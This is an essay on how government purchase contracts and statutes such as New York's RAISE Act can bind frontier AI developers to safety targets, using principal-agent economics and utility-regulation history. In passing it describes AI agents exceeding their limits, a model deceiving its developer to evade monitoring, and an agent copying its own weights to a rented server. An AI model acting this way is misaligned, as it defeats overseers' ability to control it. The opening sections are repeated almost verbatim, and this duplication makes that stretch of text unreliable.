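# Government Contracts and Independent Regulators as Ways to Control the Safety Performance of AI Developers

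## Two ways a government can bind an AI developer to a safety target

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A government can legally require such a company to prevent harm from its models in two basic ways. The first is contractual control, in which the government writes a safety duty into an agreement with the company, usually an agreement to buy its product. The second is regulatory control, in which a legislature imposes the duty on every developer the law covers and a public authority enforces it.

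Governments used contracts and independent regulators to control electricity, water and rail companies long before anyone applied either to AI. The United States now uses both for AI. *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was using federal contracts to influence frontier developers. Meanwhile, several states have passed statutes. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

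### What safety performance means

Safety performance is how well a developer actually prevents harm from its models, which can differ from how well it follows safety procedures.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them has the model and can run it without the safeguards the developer built around it. For theft, performance therefore means that no one steals the weights. Encryption, staff vetting and access rules are procedures, and a company can have all of them and still have its weights stolen.

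AI agents are another example. An AI agent is a model that can run programs, send messages and change files on a computer, whereas a chatbot only answers. Someone gives the agent a task and some limits, and its performance is how reliably it stays within those limits, including when breaking them would finish the task sooner.

Developers also train their models to refuse to give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The important measure is how often they still refuse when a determined user disguises the request, which is much harder to establish than whether the company has a refusal policy.

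A target can address any of these directly, or it can require something less ambitious, such as information. The rule "report every serious incident within 72 hours" requires only information, so a developer could obey it perfectly and still suffer a theft every month. But the rule is short, and versions of it exist in both a government purchasing clause and a statute, which makes it a good example of how the same requirement works under each instrument.

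### The 72-hour rule in a purchase contract

A government agency that wants to use a model could put the reporting rule into the contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the US federal government, did something similar with a standard clause for large language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a contractor must report, within 72 hours of discovery, a security incident that may affect government data. It must also give notice of a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of having "actual knowledge" of one.

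The rule binds the company that signs the contract, which may not be the developer. Many government AI products come from an integrator, a firm that builds another company's model into its own application. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that such a contractor remains responsible even though it does not control the model, and may depend on the model's provider to learn of an incident. To keep its promise to the government, the integrator has to get a matching promise from the developer.

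A company that signs the contract has agreed to the rule, since it could have refused and lost the sale. It may not have negotiated the wording, however, because GSA writes one text for many contracts and companies contest it at the drafting stage. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that industry heavily criticized a March 2026 draft, partly for banning AI components from outside the United States, and that GSA dropped the ban in the next version. A company that arrives after the drafting can only accept the clause or decline the contract.

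A target of reporting "every serious incident" becomes narrower when it is written into a government contract. The agency is buying a service, so its reporting rule covers only that service and the data that pass through it. If a private customer gets weapons advice from the same model, or an AI agent exceeds its task inside the developer's own laboratory, the contractor will usually not have to tell the agency, because no government data were at risk.

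The notice goes to the contracting officer, who manages the agreement for the buyer. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* also describes a right reserved by the government to run automated assessments of the model for safety, among other qualities. These would show how the model behaves under test, but would not uncover an incident that the company had not disclosed.

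The government, as the buyer, penalizes a contractor that breaks the rule. Under the GSA clause, as FedScoop reported, the government may suspend its use of the model at any time, and it can end a contract for cause. The strength of this threat depends on how much the company wants government business. A developer that does no such business, directly or through an integrator, has not agreed to the rule.

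### The same rule in a statute

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, binds AI developers by statute. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" within 72 hours to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

New York's RAISE Act binds every frontier developer whose model is developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, whether or not the company sells anything to the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether the law applies.

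Developers did not have to agree to the act, which legislators passed in June 2025 and the governor signed that December. They could still influence it, though. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, reports that the first version of the bill required developers to have outside parties evaluate their models, but that this requirement was removed from the signed text after fierce opposition.

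The New York State Senate's text defines a critical safety incident surprisingly narrowly. Theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, so stealing a copy and keeping it for later use doesn't count. An AI agent's escape from its developer's control must also have caused death or injury, unless the agent deceived the developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Help with weapons counts once harm has followed from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk by a threshold of more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

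The contract covers few companies and fairly small incidents, while the statute covers all frontier developers but only grave incidents, so neither covers "every serious incident". I don't think these limits are inherent to contracts and statutes. Legislators could have chosen a lower threshold, and a buyer with enough leverage could ask a developer for reports on all its models.

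## Two ways a government can bind an AI developer to a safety target

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government can use two basic legal instruments to get such a company to prevent harm from its models. The first is contractual control, in which the government writes a safety duty into a contract with the company, usually one to buy its product. The second is regulatory control, in which a legislature imposes the duty on every developer the law covers and a public authority enforces it.

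Governments used contracts and independent regulators to control electricity, water and rail companies long before anyone applied either to AI. The United States now uses both. Whitford (2026), in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, reported in May that the Trump administration was using federal contracts to influence frontier developers. Several states have also passed their own statutes. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one whose group revenue passed $500 million in the previous year.

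### What safety performance means

Safety performance is how well a developer prevents harm from its models. It is distinct from the procedures the developer follows, because a developer can follow them and still fail to prevent harm.

One example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the developer built around it. Performance here means that nobody steals the weights. Encryption, staff vetting and access rules are procedures, and a company can have all of them and still have its weights stolen.

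AI agents are another example. An AI agent is a model that can run programs, send messages and change files, whereas a chatbot only answers. Someone gives the agent a task and some limits. Its safety performance is how reliably it stays within those limits, including when breaking them would finish the task sooner.

A developer may train its models to refuse expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The important measure is how often the models still refuse when a determined user disguises the request, which is much harder to establish than whether the company has a refusal policy.

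A target can address any of these directly, or it can require something less demanding, such as information. The rule "report every serious incident within 72 hours" only requires information, so a developer could comply fully and still suffer a theft every month. But the rule is a useful example because it is short and versions of it exist in both a government purchasing clause and a statute.

### The 72-hour rule in a purchase contract

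A government agency that wants to use a model could put the reporting rule into the contract. A close real example is the standard clause for large language models that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the US federal government, put into effect on 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a contractor must report a security incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering it, and must give notice of a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of having "actual knowledge" of one.

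The rule binds the company that signs the contract, which may be an integrator (a firm that builds another company's model into its own application) rather than the developer. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that such a contractor can be responsible even though it does not control the underlying model, and may depend on the model's provider to learn of an incident. To keep its promise to the government, the integrator has to get a matching promise from the developer.

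A company that signs the contract has agreed to the rule, since it could have refused and lost the sale. Bargaining over the wording happens while the text is in draft, because GSA writes one text for many contracts. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that industry heavily criticized a March 2026 draft, partly for banning AI components from outside the United States, and that GSA dropped the ban in the next version. A company that arrives after the drafting usually has to accept the clause as written or forgo the contract.

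A requirement to report "every serious incident" becomes narrower when an agency writes it into a contract, because the reporting rule covers only the service the agency is buying and the data that pass through it. If a private customer obtains weapons advice from the same model, or an AI agent exceeds its task inside the developer's own laboratory, the contractor will usually not have to tell the agency, because no government data were at risk.

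The notice goes to the contracting officer, the official who manages the agreement for the government. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* also describes a right reserved by the government to run automated assessments of the model for safety and other qualities. These would show how the model behaves under test but would not uncover an incident that the company had kept quiet.

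If a contractor breaks the rule, the government penalizes it as a buyer. Under the GSA clause, the government may suspend its use of the model at any time, and it can end a contract for cause. The strength of this threat depends on how much the company wants government business. A developer that has no such business, either directly or through an integrator, has not agreed to the rule.

### The same rule in a statute

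New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes the statutory approach. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" within 72 hours to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

New York's RAISE Act binds every frontier developer whose model is developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, whether or not the company sells anything to the state. It applies regardless of where the company is headquartered, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

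Legislators passed the act in June 2025 and the governor signed it that December. Developers signed no agreement and could not decline the act, but the industry still influenced it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, reports that the first version of the bill required developers to have outside parties evaluate their models, and that this requirement was dropped from the signed text after fierce opposition.

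The New York State Senate text defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights is reportable by itself only if it results in death or bodily injury, and loss of control over a model must also cause death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even without such harm, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A model's help with weapons counts once it has contributed to catastrophic harm, which the act defines as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

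So the contract covers few companies and fairly small incidents, while the statute covers all frontier developers and mostly grave incidents. Neither covers "every serious incident". The drafters could have chosen other limits. A legislature can set a lower threshold, and a buyer with enough leverage can ask a developer for reports on all its models.

Reports go to the office, which must review them. Members of the public may also file reports, so the company is not the office's only source. The state's attorney general, rather than the office, can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the team, announced on 17 November, that will bring such cases. The duty to report applies to frontier developers of any size, but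 the penalty provision names only large ones.

The 72-hour period also starts at different times in the two versions. Under the GSA clause, it starts when the contractor has actual knowledge of a violation. In New York, it starts no later than when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which leaves a company less room to delay while it evaluates strong evidence. Both periods depend on what the company knows, so neither starts if the company never looks for problems.

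### What the overseer cannot see or foresee

Economists describe this problem in terms of a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about how it went. (This sense of "agent" is unrelated to AI agents.) In both versions of the 72-hour rule, the government is the principal and the company is the agent.

Hidden action, also called moral hazard, is effort by the agent that the principal cannot observe directly. For example, two developers could each file no reports for a year, though one keeps detailed logs, has staff who read them, and had no incidents, while the other keeps poor logs and had several. The two would look identical to the contracting officer or the office in New York. Writing the rule into a statute does not remove the problem, although it may give the overseer legal powers to investigate.

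An incomplete contract is one that cannot specify in advance what should happen in every circumstance. Suppose an AI agent copies its own weights to a rented server, without hurting anyone or involving government data. Most people would call this serious, but whether the contractor has to report it depends on wording drafted with other events in mind. If the contract doesn't cover the event, the parties have to renegotiate, or the buyer has to fall back on a broad right such as suspending use. Statutes also have gaps, but the legislature can amend them, or a regulator can fill in the detail if the legislature has given it that power. New York has made a modest provision for revision by requiring the office to publish a yearly report from 2028 that includes any changes it recommends to the act.

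An independent regulator is a public authority with its own legal powers and some protection from both ministers and the firms it oversees. Typical protections are fixed terms for its leaders and a budget that a minister cannot cut at will. Independence comes in degrees. The New York office has statutory duties, and a levy on large frontier developers pays its running costs, but it reports to the superintendent of financial services and so is part of an executive department. A contracting officer fits the definition even less well, because that official works for the customer.

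### Licences and concessions

Some arrangements combine features of an agreement, which a company may refuse, and a law, which applies whether or not the company agrees. *Development of Regulation*, part of the Regulation Body of Knowledge's online reference on utilities, explains that some countries issue licences that set the conditions under which an operator provides its service, others sign concession contracts or franchises, and others rely mainly on statutes that define the duties of all operators.

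A licence is a permission with conditions, one of which would be the 72-hour rule. It resembles a contract in that the developer applies for it and the authority can set terms for that particular developer. But a company that turns down a contract loses only one customer, while a statute bars it from operating at all without a licence.

OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. This requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because the developer does not have to show that its models are safe in order to file.

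A concession is a signed agreement under which a private operator owns public-service assets, or at least takes responsibility for them, for a set number of years. Unlike an ordinary purchase, it can govern how the operator treats users who did not sign it. In AI, a government might build a data centre, give a developer the right to operate it for fifteen years, and require a report on every serious incident with any model trained there. The requirement would cover models the government never buys, but it would end when the concession did.

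In practice, governments combine these forms. The Regulation Body of Knowledge explains that a government may need legislation before it can issue a licence or grant a concession, while the licence or concession sets out the detailed rights and obligations. A privatised company may be bound by both a statute and a licence.

### The instruments in force, and the choice between them

The GSA clause is the main general contract instrument in the United States. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic products joined the agency's purchasing schedule in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Several developers also have voluntary testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 bind developers by law, and New York's act and Illinois's SB 315 will follow at the start of 2027,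 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

One argument for setting and enforcing a safety target for frontier developers by statute is that a purchase contract leaves out any developer that does not supply the government. An argument for a contract is that it may be faster. GSA went from first draft to a clause in effect in about seven months, while New York's act takes effect about eighteen months after it passed. This is only one comparison, and the GSA clause is less secure because it was issued as a policy that GSA can rescind, with formal rulemaking still to come. Other considerations are harder to judge from the texts, among them how much the overseer can find out, what it can take away from a company that fails, and whether it wants anything from that company besides safety.

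## Why safety effort is hard to buy or to command

Because of hidden action, a government cannot check safety effort on delivery as it would an order of desks. It has to attach a penalty to something it can observe, such as a discovered failure or the findings of an inspection. In a small model, the size of the penalty needed to persuade a developer to make the effort differs greatly between these two cases.

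### Punishing failures

Suppose a developer is considering a year of extra testing and monitoring that would cost c. This effort would lower the probability of a serious failure during the year from p₀ to p₁, which is still above zero. If a failure occurs, investigators trace it to the developer with probability q, and the developer then loses S, which could be a fine, damages or the profit from a cancelled contract.

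A developer that skips the effort expects to lose p₀qS. One that makes the effort spends c and still expects to lose p₁qS. If the developer cares only about its average financial result, it makes the effort when

c + p₁qS ≤ p₀qS, which rearranges to **q(p₀ − p₁)S ≥ c**.

The left side of the rearranged inequality is the expected penalty that the developer avoids by making the effort. Economists call the inequality an incentive condition.

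In an invented example, safety effort costs $50 million and halves the probability of failure from 2% to 1%, and investigators trace half of all failures. If the penalty for a traced failure is S, the effort reduces the developer's expected penalty by 0.5 × 0.01 × S, or 0.5% of S. That reduction covers the cost of the effort only if S is at least $10 billion.

This is a simplified version of a standard model of accidents. In Shavell's (1983) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the firm can choose any level of spending on care, x, instead of all or nothing. It minimises x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}, where h is the harm an accident would cause and y is the firm's assets. The last term is capped at y because a firm cannot pay more than it has.

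The effort is worthwhile for society when (p₀ − p₁)h ≥ c, which in the example means a harm of at least $5 billion. The penalty has to be twice that because half of all failures go untraced. In general, a penalty of h/q would make the effort worthwhile for the developer exactly when it is worthwhile for society.

The problem is much worse for rare harms. Suppose the failure is a hundred times less likely, so that the same $50 million reduces its probability from 0.02% to 0.01%. The required penalty rises to $1 trillion. The effort is still worth making if the failure would cause more than $500 billion in harm, which a severe pandemic could easily do. But it's hard to see how anyone could collect the penalty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) put the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each.

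### Firms that cannot pay

A firm can't pay a penalty larger than its assets, a limit known as the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm and treats the prospect exactly like a liability of $30,000. Its example of a firm is an electric utility with assets of $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely. A frontier developer likewise decides whether to train or release a model and how much to spend on making it safe.

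In the invented example, a developer with $4 billion in assets would spend at most 0.5 × 0.01 × $4 billion, or $20 million, on a safety effort that costs $50 million, so it would not make the effort. Raising the fine from $4 billion to $10 billion would not change its decision, because it cannot pay more than its assets.

A firm can also escape a penalty if nobody traces the harm to it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and distinguish it from inability to pay. If investigators trace only one failure in ten, a government can compensate with a larger penalty, provided the firm can pay it. Once the penalty exceeds the firm's assets, the government has to trace more failures or penalize something other than failure. Tracing could be hard for AI because an attacker might have used models from three companies,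 and investigators might never establish which one supplied the crucial step.

The required penalty also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the developer pays whenever it causes a failure. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so a careful developer avoids the whole expected penalty. The condition then becomes p₀qS ≥ c, and the required penalty in the example falls from $10 billion to $5 billion. This is why Shavell found the judgment-proof problem less pronounced under negligence. But a court applying the negligence rule must determine afterwards how much care the developer took, which brings back the hidden-action problem.

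Trout considered whether AI developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that the large technology companies could pay it and many startups could not, while for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money. His figures date from mid-2025, and these companies' finances have changed so much since then that the figures can't establish whether any particular startup could pay now.

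Insurance could make more money available, but a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. A law could instead require cover or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. An insurer that can't see what a developer is doing is in much the same position as the government. Requiring cover or assets may also shut out firms with little money whose activity would be worthwhile.

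### Inspecting the effort

An inspector could check whether the developer made the effort, without waiting for a failure. Let m be the probability that an inspector catches a developer that skipped it. If inspectors visit half of all developers each year and notice missing effort half the time, m is 0.25. A developer that skips the effort expects to lose mS, and one that makes it spends c and pays no penalty. The incentive condition is now

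**mS ≥ c**.

With m = 0.25 and c = $50 million, a penalty of $200 million is enough. This is one-fiftieth of the $10 billion needed when the government punishes only failures, and the developer with $4 billion in assets could pay it. The required penalty does not depend on the probability of failure, so it is still $200 million when the failure is a hundred times rarer. This is the main economic argument for inspection when harms are rare and severe.

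The main weakness of inspection is that somebody has to know whether a procedure improves safety performance, since inspection can ensure only that developers follow it. Even if the required testing were nearly useless, reducing the probability of failure only from 2% to 1.9%, the same $200 million penalty would still make developers carry it out.

Inspectors also make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume in their model of regulation and litigation that both courts and regulators misjudge whether a firm should have taken precautions. If inspectors wrongly condemn a careful developer with probability e, the condition becomes (m − e)S ≥ c. With e = 0.05, the required penalty rises from $200 million to $250 million. If inspectors are as likely to condemn a careful developer as a careless one, no penalty, however large, will induce effort.

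A regulator may also not know how much care each firm should take. In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator knows only the average harm that firms could cause, so it sets one standard for the average firm. Less dangerous firms then take more care than is worthwhile, and more dangerous firms take too little. Liability lets each firm use its own knowledge of the risk. Shavell concluded that regulation does better than liability when injured parties rarely sue, firms have few assets, or firms pose similar risks. Using both is often better than using either alone, because a moderate standard requires some care from every firm and the threat of liability leads riskier firms to exceed it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) also considers administrative costs.

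There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could examine each one and would not need to set a standard for the average developer. It would still know less than the developer about what a new model can do.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a model of companies that build and use large language models. In this model, audits and fines increase investment in safety without public funding, but they reduce the profits from adopting language models and so might slow adoption. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it supports the claim that a working audit system would change companies' behaviour, but provides little evidence on whether anyone could build one for the risks that are hardest to observe. The value of m for a real developer depends on what auditors can find out.

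### What a contract can threaten and what a law can

A contract must also satisfy what economists call a participation condition, because the developer can refuse to sign. Let V be the developer's profit from the contract before it pays for the extra safety effort. The developer signs only if V covers the cost of that effort plus any penalties it expects to pay even if it makes the effort.

If the government inspects effort accurately, a careful developer expects no penalties, so it signs when the contract's profit (V) at least covers the cost of the safety effort (c). A contract that offers $30 million in profit in return for $50 million of safety effort will attract only bidders that would have made the effort anyway. The government can raise the price, but taxpayers then pay for the safety effort.

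If the contract punishes failures, the developer signs when V ≥ c + p₁qS. With the $10 billion penalty, p₁qS is $50 million, so by this formula a contract with just over $100 million in profit would be worth signing. But a company's board is unlikely to accept a 1-in-200 chance of losing $10 billion for such a small gain. It would ask for a much higher price or refuse.

Buyers more often threaten to end the contract. S then cannot exceed the developer's expected remaining profit from the contract plus the value of any later contracts it would lose. Suppose these total $300 million. With inspections, the threat gives the developer an incentive of 0.25 × $300 million = $75 million, which is enough to induce the $50 million effort. If the government waits for failures, the incentive is only $1.5 million. The threat of losing a contract of this size could therefore induce safety effort that the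 government can inspect, but would have almost no effect on effort that it can't.

The threat of losing a contract is even weaker when an integrator signs it, because the developer whose model the integrator uses would lose only its share of that business.

A regulator doesn't need the developer's signature. The penalty it can threaten is limited by three things:

- The legal maximum. If a law allows at most $1 million, New York's figure for a first violation, then with m = 0.25 the threat would justify at most $250,000 of safety effort.
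- The developer's assets, for the reasons above.
- The developer's power to move. If complying would cost more than the profit that the developer makes in the jurisdiction, it can leave.

A regulator also faces a participation condition, because developers can move. But moving its headquarters is not enough for a developer to escape a law like New York's, so leaving may mean losing all its customers in the jurisdiction. The threat to leave is more credible against a small state than against the United States or the European Union.

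If a regulator can stop a company from selling a model, the company also risks losing revenue that may far exceed the maximum fine.

### Rewards for speed and capability

The developer in the model makes only one decision, but real developers divide the same engineers, computing power and management attention among making AI systems more capable, delivering them on time and making them safe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out what happens when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them.

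Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with the dispute over tying teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters expect such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents expect teachers to concentrate on the basic skills that the tests cover and give less attention to creative thinking and good writing. Teachers may also manipulate the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 after giving her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

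The formal result assumes an agent with one measured task and one unmeasured task, who finds an hour of either equally hard. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that depends on the measured task. Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one is no harder for the agent and increases the bonus, so any bonus, however small, draws all the effort to the measured task. If the principal gets no benefit without some effort on the unmeasured task, the best contract pays only a fixed sum. This holds even if the agent doesn't mind risk, whereas earlier theories explained weak incentives by agents' dislike of risk.

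In home remodelling, one of their examples, delays are common and can be very disruptive, yet few contracts reward the builder for finishing on time. They attribute this to the homeowner also wanting courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure and which a builder in a hurry would neglect. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can better specify and check quality.

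The fixed payment works because the agent does some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are happy to work up to a point and will divide that work between tasks as the principal wishes. Similarly, an AI developer may put some effort into safety because its staff care about safety or because it wants a good reputation. A large bonus for early delivery could reduce that effort.

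Usually the tasks compete only partly. Ignoring errors in measurement, the best bonus for one more unit of the measured task is then

value of that unit − (value of a unit of unmeasured effort × units of unmeasured effort lost).

Suppose a buyer values one unit of delivery speed at $10 million and one unit of safety effort at $20 million, and each extra unit of speed causes the developer to give up 0.4 units of safety effort. The best bonus per unit of speed is $10 million − (0.4 × $20 million) = $2 million. If the developer gave up 0.5 units, the best bonus would be zero, and if it gave up more, the buyer should penalise speed. If each unit of speed instead added 0.4 units of safety effort, the best bonus would be $18 million.

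Trout argues that whether safety competes with the things customers pay for depends on the risk. When a model presents false claims as fact, customers notice and may not buy, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Work on rare catastrophes brings no comparable advantage, because customers are unlikely to notice whether the developer has done it. On this view, competition shifts developers' effort away from preventing the rare accidents that most need outside control and toward preventing frequent, visible ones.

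A government that buys a model can remove its own bonus for early delivery, but not the much larger rewards that the developer gets from private customers for releasing a more capable model. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can encourage an unmeasured task by restricting the tasks that compete with it, and that such restrictions are common where performance is hard to assess. A law could do this by forbidding the release of any frontier model until the developer has finished certain tests, so that early release would bring no reward from any customer in the jurisdiction. A purchase contract can usually delay only the version that the government is buying.

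They also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the measured tasks don't distract anyone from the others. A developer could apply this by paying its safety staff a fixed salary with no bonus for product launches, though that wouldn't help much if they still had to compete with the product team for computing power.

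The same diversion can happen within safety work. If inspectors check that a developer ran its weapons tests but cannot tell whether anyone watches what its AI agents do inside the company, the developer has a reason to move staff from watching agents to running tests. The condition mS ≥ c would hold for the tests, but overall safety might get worse.

Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that rewards should be weak when the agent also looks after something valuable that is hard to measure. The evidence they cite comes mainly from sales and fast food. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. Owners of franchised restaurants kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of similar restaurants owned by the chain typically received no performance pay. These patterns fit the theory,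 but they concern ordinary commercial incentives and don't establish how strongly AI developers would respond.

### Several principals

A frontier developer also has several principals. A defence ministry may want the most capable model as soon as possible, a regulator may want fewer failures, and investors may want growth. Trout calculated in 2025 that investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expected very fast growth.

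The developer responds to all of these incentives together. Suppose the $50 million safety effort also delays a release by two months, which costs the developer a $30 million bonus from the ministry and reduces the company's value to investors by $100 million. The effort's total cost to the developer is now $180 million. To induce it, an inspector with m = 0.25 needs a penalty of $720 million, up from $200 million, and a regulator that punishes only failures needs one of $36 billion. Part of the increase in each penalty offsets the bonus that another part of the government pays for speed.

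Principals can also make demands that conflict directly. A ministry might want a model that answers its analysts' questions about biological weapons, while a regulator wants the model to refuse such questions. The developer could build two versions, but it would then have to protect the less restricted one from theft. If it can't satisfy both principals, it will tend to obey the one that can impose the larger loss.

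Britain's early telephone system is an example of one principal's interests prevailing. According to Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, the government nationalised the service in 1912 and the Treasury wanted revenue from it. This helps explain why the network received little investment until the 1960s, and why customers faced poor service and long waiting lists.

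Having several overseers can also help, particularly if they want the same thing. If two bodies inspect independently and each has a 25% chance of noticing missing effort, the chance that at least one notices is about 44%, which lowers the required penalty from $200 million to about $114 million. One overseer may also be able to correct another's bad decisions. Aubert and Laffont suggest that when Congress created the US Federal Trade Commission in 1914, with powers close to those the Department of Justice already had over competition, it may have wanted the two bodies to limit each other's discretion. But inspections are expensive, and each body may do fewer of them, hoping the other will do the work.

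### Assumptions that fit AI developers badly

In the model, the developer knows how much its effort reduces the risk, but nobody knows p₀ or p₁ for a catastrophe that has never happened. If the developer in the original example believes that the effort reduces the probability of failure by only a tenth of a percentage point, the penalty needed to induce that effort rises from $10 billion to $100 billion. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many startups. In an extension of Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator has some information about the risk that firms lack, so it can set a standard that corrects for their underestimates, though a regulator that also underestimates the risk will set the standard too low. Inspection can also help when a developer underestimates the risk, because the developer only has to believe that it might be caught.

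The model also leaves out what a failure would cost the developer even without a penalty. Suppose a failure would cost it $2 billion in lost customers and repairs, whether or not investigators traced the cause. The effort then saves it an expected $20 million, so penalties have to make up only the other $30 million. A penalty of $6 billion for failures would be enough, or $120 million with inspections. But some of the costs of a failure fall on the developer's rivals, because a disaster at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation. Rivals also benefit from safety research that they didn't pay for. Trout counts both as reasons why developers may invest too little in safety.

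Money may not be the main motive either. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. The industry's leaders, he notes, describe artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, as something that could decide humanity's future. Someone who believes this might accept a very large fine to build it first. The same belief could instead make a developer more careful, so it isn't clear whether it makes the model's penalties too low or too high. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and his article argues for compulsory insurance, but his doubts about the importance of judgment-proofness (a firm's inability to pay for all the harm it causes) run against his own earlier work.

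Finally, the model assumes that someone can impose the penalty after a failure. A developer may expect the government to rescue it because the government or the economy depends on its AI systems, which reduces the S it expects to face. A catastrophe that destroyed the courts or killed most people would leave nobody to impose the penalty. No penalty for failure could deter a developer from risking such a catastrophe, so any control on that risk would have to take effect before the failure.

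## What electricity, water and rail showed about contracts and regulators

A penalty for unsafe work is useful only while the duty it enforces still applies. In electricity, water and rail, that duty may have to last twenty or thirty years. Over that time, costs change, elections replace governments, and each side learns how much the other depends on it. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether a contract can handle these changes or whether the government needs a regulator.

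### Auctioning a monopoly

Most cities have one water network, because a second set of pipes under the same streets would cost a lot and add little. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. In the 1960s most economists thought governments had to regulate such a firm's prices, because no competitor would keep them down.

Harold Demsetz argued in 1968 that a city served by a single utility could get a competitive price without a regulator. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) describes his proposal, in which the city auctions the right to serve, called a franchise, to the firm that offers customers the lowest price. Only one firm would win the franchise, but several could bid for it. Suppose three firms could supply a household with water at a cost of $20, $22 and $25 a month. The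 firm with the lowest cost would have to bid just under $22 to be sure of winning, although it could charge far more as an unregulated monopolist.

Edwin Chadwick, a British reformer, had recommended the same idea before Demsetz, proposing "competition for the field" in 1859 for railways, gas, water and even burials. Richard Posner, an American legal scholar, recommended it in 1972 for cable television, which became its main test.

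### What happens after the auction

Oliver Williamson and Victor Goldberg replied separately in 1976. They argued that an auction on price works well when the buyer cares only about price, but that a city also cares about quality and reliability, which are hard to reduce to one number. Their larger objection was about what happens after the city awards the contract.

A water company has to build pipes that last for decades and are useless anywhere else, so it will want a long contract before it spends the money. But nobody can foresee thirty years of changes in costs, demand and technology, so the contract will be incomplete. The parties can add rules for adjusting prices, auditing accounts and settling disputes, but Williamson and Goldberg pointed out that these arrangements start to look much like a regulator, with similar costs.

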